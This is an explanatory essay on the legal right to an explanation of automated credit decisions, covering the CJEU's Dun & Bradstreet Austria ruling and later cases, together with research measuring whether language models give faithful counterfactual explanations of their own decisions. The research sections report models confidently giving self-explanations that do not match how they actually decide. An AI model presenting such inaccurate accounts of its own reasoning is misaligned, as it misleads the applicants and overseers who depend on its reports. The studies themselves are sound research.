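CK, an Austrian customer whose full name the courts withheld, was in much the same position as Ben. A phone company refused her a contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment, but the information the agency sent her made her look like a very good customer. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, what people can demand to know about an automated decision.

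### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with CK, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

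D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight when it calculated her score. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how D&B had reached its forecast. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that D&B had already done enough, even though D&B had provided no further information since the ruling.

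CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had given her on each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022, the court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure EU law requires.

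The expert's list would have helped Ben. The lender's formula would have shown him the exception, and he could have confirmed it with a year of other applicants' results.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

The case depended on three passages in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

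Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Neither article mentions an explanation of a decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law and do not create rights by themselves.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 article that no such right existed. They argued that the recital could not add a right that Article 22 left out, and that "the logic involved" meant how a system works in general rather than why it reached one decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights.

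Edwards and Veale thought Article 15 might cover individual decisions, because people can use it after a decision as well as before. But they expected it to help few people, since it seemed to apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement, and companies could invoke trade secrets.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. The court thereby rejected another possible defence for a credit agency, that it only supplied a score and the phone company made the decision. CK's case had been on hold until that ruling.

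### What the CJEU decided

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the automated process works and the result it produced for them. It argued mainly from purpose, reasoning that people have a right to contest these decisions and cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour had reasoned the same way in his advisory Opinion before the judgment. The ruling is much closer to Selbst and Powles's view than to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's.

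Under the ruling, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain the specific result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a company cannot refuse to give one because its model is complicated. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

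The CJEU added that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not use that term or order D&B to give one. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it said only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

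The CJEU held that if a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

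The Advocate General expected few such conflicts, because companies don't have to give people algorithms they could not understand. Edwards and Veale had hoped that explanations built from outside the model would get around trade secrecy. After this ruling, secrecy alone no longer justifies telling people nothing, regardless of how the company builds its explanations.

### Checking that the explanation is true

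The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the information she receives. It feared that companies could otherwise send people incorrect information and leave them with a worthless right.

The CJEU held that people's right to check whether their personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves. If D&B had not shown CK the profile it actually produced for the phone company, she could demand it. D&B also had to explain how it had reached its actual result and why that result differed from the favourable one it had reported.

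The Advocate General had recommended in the Opinion that people receive enough information to check that it is accurate and that the method and criteria really lead to the result. They should also learn how the company weighted the criteria. The CJEU included neither requirement in its answer, and it did not adopt the expert's list. It may have rejected these ideas or left them to national courts.

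This matters more for Ana than for Ben. CK could tell something was wrong because a very good credit rating contradicted the refusal, and Ben could notice a similar contradiction. But if the lender told Ana she needed an income of 40, as the small surrogate tree implied, nothing in the explanation would look wrong. She has a right to an account of the procedure actually applied, but the ruling gives her no clear way to check whether she received one. A regulator could test the explanation against the lender's model, since the GDPR lets regulators demand all the information they need for their work.

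### Whether a surrogate would be enough

The CJEU did not assess any of the methods that computer scientists use, so how they would fare is a matter of interpretation.

Suppose the lender gives Ben the surrogate "income + 2 × savings at least 50", which agrees with its model for 97% of applicants. The surrogate approves Ben, so it cannot describe the procedure that refused him. D&B's explanation had the same fault, because equal weighting gave CK a good result, while the actual assessment gave a bad one. The CJEU required D&B to explain the actual assessment. The lender could hardly defend itself by citing the 97% agreement, because Ben's right concerns his own result.

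For Ana, the same surrogate is probably good enough. It gives the true reason she was refused and omits only an exception that did not affect her. The CJEU cited regulators' guidelines that say companies should find simple ways to convey the reasons and need not disclose the full algorithm.

The applicant with an income of 18 and savings of 14, who would fall into the exception if she relied on the surrogate, is a harder case. She could argue that the exception is one of the lender's principles. The lender could answer that the exception played no part in her refusal, and the CJEU based the right on understanding and contesting a past decision. The court did not mention helping people get a better result next time, which is one of the aims Wachter and colleagues set for counterfactuals.

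The CJEU requires people to be able to understand which of their data the company used. A surrogate that uses different data would not meet this requirement, however high its fidelity. Even if a surrogate based on postcode matched every decision, Ana would wrongly conclude from it that the lender had used her postcode.

LIME has a related problem because it limits the number of features it shows. If a model uses a hundred features, a ten-feature explanation might identify the most influential ones, but it would not tell people about all the data used. A company could attach a full list, but it would still need to make sure that the weights were right for the person, unlike the wide-neighbourhood weights for Ben.

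Some other kinds of explanation look more like supplements. The Advocate General thought anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand a decision, which supports the use of case-based explanations. But a list of past borrowers does not describe what the lender did with Ben's data, and neither do statistics about other refused applicants or the model's error rate.

### Whether one counterfactual would be enough

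The lender could truthfully tell Ben that it would have approved him with an income of 30, which is the type of information the CJEU mentioned. Commentators disagree about how much to infer from that part of the ruling.

The law firm Covington concludes in *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025) that describing the effect of different data "may suffice" in profiling cases. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, treats that description as a required part of every explanation. The law firm Taylor Wessing goes further in *ECJ on scoring* (2025), advising that companies must provide detailed information on data and formulas.

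Covington's reading is closest to the ruling's wording, since the CJEU wrote that a court "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The blog describes this option as a duty. Taylor Wessing's reading is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's statement that a complex formula does not meet the requirement, although a company may choose to supply one along with an explanation.

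Even on Covington's reading, one counterfactual is probably not enough for Ben. The CJEU based the right on people's ability to contest decisions, and neither this counterfactual nor the one with savings of 15 would show him the rule he might want to contest.

The lender could solve the problem by writing "we refuse applicants with savings above 15,000 euros and incomes under 30,000". The ruling rejects complex formulas, but this sentence is short and anyone can understand it. If the lender wanted to keep the exception secret, it would have to submit it to a regulator or court. If a model has thousands of such exceptions, nobody may be able to write such a sentence, and a court would have to decide how much approximation it can accept.

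### How courts and regulators have applied the ruling

After the ruling, CK's case went back to Vienna, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves national courts to decide the case. On 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service companies about the judgment.

A German court soon ordered a specific form of the explanation the CJEU had suggested. The plaintiff had applied to several banks for loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros, and they had all refused. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (April 2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) ordered a credit agency to list the data behind each score it had sent the banks and to state, for each item, what the score would have been without that item. The court also awarded her 3,000 euros in damages and held that trade secrecy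 did not prevent disclosure.

If either of two missed payments is enough to lower a score to the minimum, removing just one changes nothing, and the agency could report that neither mattered. To avoid this common problem, the court ordered the agency to group similar items that have no effect individually and to state the score without the whole group.

This works well for entries in a credit file, which an agency can leave out, but less well for figures such as income. If the lender treated a missing figure as zero, it would refuse Ben if his savings were left out (a total of 28) or if his income was left out (a total of 32). Ben would learn nothing about the exception from these two statements, even though both were true. The order comes from a first-instance court, so other courts need not follow it.

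Regulators have fined companies that gave only general answers about why they refused a customer. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank that had refused a customer with a high income and good credit rating. According to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and did not address the customer's own case. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros over automated refusals of credit card applications. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the company had answered customers with boilerplate.

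Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has limited who can demand an explanation. In June 2026, the court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned a judgment in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019, because the lower court had not established that anyone had used the score to decide against him. It held that Article 15(1)(h) requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect, not just the possibility of one. On this reading, Ana does not have the right Edwards and Veale had wanted, to explore the lender's model before she applies. People who never learn how a company used their score may also struggle to get an explanation.

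### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law, also gives people a right to an explanation. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company or authority must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

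Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. It could therefore help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score and then made the final decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also requires an explanation of the system's "role", which may involve less than explaining the procedure actually applied.

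It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union published amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, with those for Annex III systems now applying from 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change or postpone Article 86, so on paper the right has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable.

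Two other provisions may leave the right with little practical effect for now. The article that defines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed rules, so a company could argue that no system has that status yet. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit model in use today. No court has tested either interpretation. The postponement also covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, so many people won't know they have anything to ask about.

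### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be specific, and a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

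This wording resembles the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", and a surrogate that names the wrong factors would fail both tests. But under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An American lender could tell Ben that the reasons were "income" and "savings". Both would be accurate, and he would almost certainly conclude that he had saved too little.

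## Language models asked for counterfactuals to their own decisions

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and responds to written instructions. A lender could use one to decide loan applications and write the reasons for each refusal. If Ana asked what would have got her the loan, the model would produce a fluent answer in seconds.

Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the answer is true. A search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed computes the model's output for each changed record, but a language model can write "we would have approved an income of 40" without having assessed an applicant with that income. To check the claim, someone has to submit the changed record to the model as a new application in a new conversation. If the earlier claim is still in the context, the model may give a decision that matches it instead of assessing the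 record on its merits.

### Three tables with a known boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such claims on three small tables that contain every possible combination of values:

- income: does a person of a given age and education earn over $50,000? (1,920 records)
- house prices: does a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost over $1.5 million? (1,600 records)
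- heart disease: does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 records)

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first classified every record in each table, which revealed its entire decision boundary. These predictions didn't need to be correct, since the experiment concerned only how well a model describes its own decisions. The researchers then asked the model to revise each record so that its prediction would have been the opposite. They checked each answer by looking up the model's earlier prediction for the revised record.

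With the whole boundary known, they could also find the smallest change that would have worked. Their distance measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results, so that 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the table. The excess distance of an answer is

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original record, x′ is the model's answer and x* is the nearest record for which the model predicts the opposite. Mayne and colleagues average this over valid answers only.

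Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the imaginary lender, and that incomes range from 0 to 100 and savings from 0 to 40. Ana's nearest approved record has an income of 42, at a distance of (4/100 + 0/40)/2 = 0.02. If the model told her she needed an income of 74, the record with that income would be 0.18 away, an excess of 0.16. The answer would be valid, but she would be trying to earn an extra 36,000 euros a year when 4,000 would be enough.

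### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

o3 averaged an excess of 0.16 on the income table when Mayne and colleagues asked for a counterfactual without saying how large the change should be. They also ran a version that asked for the smallest possible change and explained how to measure it. This table averages their results over the seven models.

| Data | Request | Valid answers | Excess distance of valid answers | Exactly minimal answers |
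|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When o3 was free to make any change, its answers were always valid on all three tables, but they overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. Asked to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is true, but anyone could have guessed it without knowing anything about o3. Ben would learn just as little if he were told that the lender would approve him with the highest possible income and savings.

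Asking for the smallest change produced the opposite failure. Average validity on the income table fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The share of exactly minimal answers rose from 2.89% to 14.9% across all models and tables, but no model got above 32% on any table. The small excess distances in these rows look better than they should because they exclude failed answers. A tiny change usually works only if the record was already next to the boundary, so the average covers mostly easy cases.

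An applicant would probably be worse off with an answer too small to change the decision than with one larger than necessary. An income of 74 would at least get Ana the loan, unlike the 40 that the small surrogate tree gave her. The tree's error came from using a second model, whereas here the model that made the decision gives a wrong answer about its own behavior.

More capable models did not reliably do better. When asked for the smallest change, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income (67%), o3 on house prices (40%) and the smaller DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease (34%). Mayne and colleagues also tried other distance measures, including the one based on the MAD, and reworded the request in twenty ways. The trade-off persisted in both checks, but they ran them only on Llama 3.3 70B.

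### Why the answers fail

Unstable predictions explain few of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income table. A language model's answers can vary with the wording of a question, which could leave it with no stable boundary to describe. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and had the model classify the table again each time. The predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the model's original invalid answers remained invalid under all 50 wordings.

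The models might also have been unable to compute the distances. To test this, Mayne and colleagues gave them a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest. The models that don't reason at length before answering scored 58% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures. The two DeepSeek-R1 models scored about 99% and o3 got all 1,000 questions right, but all three still failed at the main task.

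The remaining possible cause is poor self-prediction, since to find its nearest counterfactual, a model has to work out what it would decide about records it hasn't yet seen. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly, but it described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model and never tried to predict its own decisions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because such texts may not faithfully record how a model reaches its answer.

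Mayne and colleagues then told the model to consider at least five candidates and predict its own decision on each. It did so, but validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. Its predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

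A lender can treat the suggested records only as starting points and test each one on a fresh copy of the model, as it would with a surrogate tree.

### Counterfactuals in ordinary text

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports a similar experiment on text, with seven models and six datasets. The experiment measured validity but could not measure excess distance, because nobody can list every possible text.

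Depending on the model, 42% to 99% of the counterfactuals were valid for film reviews, 33% to 90% for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and 0% to 13% for school maths problems. In one maths problem, Llama 70B had to change the weights of some sweets so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and when it solved that problem afresh, it answered 26.

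The maths results probably depend as much on arithmetic ability as on self-knowledge. The model had to hit one exact number without writing out its working, whereas a film review has only two possible labels, and swapping "terrible" for "great" is an obvious way to change the label.

The experiment also shows why the check needs a new conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed in view, the validity of one Mistral model's maths counterfactuals rose from 0% to 86%, while the validity of Llama 70B's counterfactuals for decisions about people fell from 90% to 77%. A lender that tested explanations within the same conversation could therefore overestimate or underestimate their validity.

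Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better than larger ones from the same family, but in their main table the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a clearer trend in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for counterfactuals to film reviews and to pairs of sentences. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

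Asking the model to name the key evidence first and then edit only that made the edits smaller. They also fell more often on words people had marked as important, but they changed the model's decision less often. A reader would probably find these explanations more convincing, even though they are less faithful.

### Predicting a model's other answers

When a model explains its own decision, it usually gives reasons rather than a counterfactual, so there is no changed input to submit to it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test for such cases, counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the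 reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

Chen and colleagues use two scores. Precision is the share of related questions on which the reader correctly predicts the model's answer, counting only questions the explanation bears on. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when the explanation applies to more varied questions. The two scores were practically unrelated, so a general explanation can still be imprecise.

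On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. GPT-4 once said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more faithful.

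Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because readers might have predicted most of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, corrected for this by having five language models make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

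gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers made a perfect score impossible, but for the two models where the researchers estimated the highest possible gain, it was 78% and 91%, far above the actual gains of about 35%.

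For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the related case wrong. Asked whether a car should swerve, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die instead of four women and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The gain was lowest for explanations of moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for those of diabetes predictions, at 43%.

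These results are compatible with the failures on the small tables. Like LIME's weights, a self-explanation can correctly identify which factors influence a model's decisions without giving Ana the figure she needs, and a rough idea of the criteria is often enough to predict the decision for another applicant.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that both people and other language models predicted a model's answers to related questions better after reading its explanations. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers constructed those questions and on who was predicting. A weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, mainly because the stronger one needed less help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for readers can make predictions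 without using the explanation, so their scores may not apply to people.

### Newer models and the question of self-knowledge

The models that failed on the small tables are now old. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one, the model has to write an edit that would change its answer. This is similar to the earlier task, but to score, the edit has to work and need not be minimal. In another, the model has to predict whether a given edit would change its answer.

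Newer models still make simple mistakes on these questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. When Zeng and colleagues inserted a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both models had predicted that the insertion would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would use at least one of a list of common built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did.

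Raw accuracy can be misleading, because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score that this fixed guess would get. By that measure, most models did better than the fixed guess but fell well short of the maximum, and several of the strongest models did worse than smaller ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

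Researchers disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's explanations of its own decisions produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

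Zeng and colleagues, however, found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour, and a stronger model could predict a weaker one's behaviour better than the weaker model itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Much of what looks like self-description may therefore be general knowledge about AI systems. Any advantage from self-knowledge seems too small for a lender to rely on, and an explanation needs the same check whichever model wrote it.

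### Training models to explain themselves

Models may be poor at predicting themselves because nobody trains them to do it, in which case training might help. Zeng and colleagues generated edits to questions from about 100 datasets, recorded whether each edit changed the model's answer, and rewarded the model for predicting this correctly. Average skill improved in all three model families, with some transfer to kinds of question not used in training.

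In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used less artificial material. They looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find out what caused it. They then trained two Qwen models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases, including cases from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an outside model make such predictions.

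Training the models to write explanations in their own words had mixed results. The explanations helped weak language models predict the trained models' behaviour, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models that had learned from examples could identify which factors influenced a decision, but struggled to mention them when asked to explain it.

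Other researchers reward the explanation directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to produce reasoning from which a second model can predict their answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the improvement was 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses a similar reward and gives the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but an accurate statement of it lets an auditor predict where the model will go wrong.

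A model trained to report how it decides may also succeed by reciting a stored fact. In one experiment, researchers trained models to choose between products using secret weights on five features, much as a lender weights income and savings, and the models could then report the weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have stored a fact about the weights alongside the habit of using them. The report could then become false if later training changed how the model decides. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict, so a lender would have to repeat its checks after every round of training.

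### From small tables to open-ended answers

Mayne and colleagues could prove that the model had missed a nearer counterfactual because their table was small enough for them to have its decision on every record. They expect models to do worse with more features, since the search gets harder. That is reasonable for numerical records like Ana's, but the percentages don't apply to text, where it may be obvious that changing a single word would change the decision.

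Most tasks people give language models have no such boundary. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers, and running it twice can give two different ones. Chen and colleagues describe a model that explains its summary by saying that names are important. A reader could believe this, write a summary full of names and still not match the model's. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations must allow for this variation and not treat a single run as conclusive.

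Karvonen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by choosing one feature of the answer and counting how often it appears. When asked to explain a piece of code, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and minimum. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. This method shows that a counterfactual is valid for an open-ended answer, but only with respect to the counted feature. It can't show that the counterfactual is minimal, because there is no complete list of prompts to search and no agreed way to judge which of two rewordings is the smaller change.
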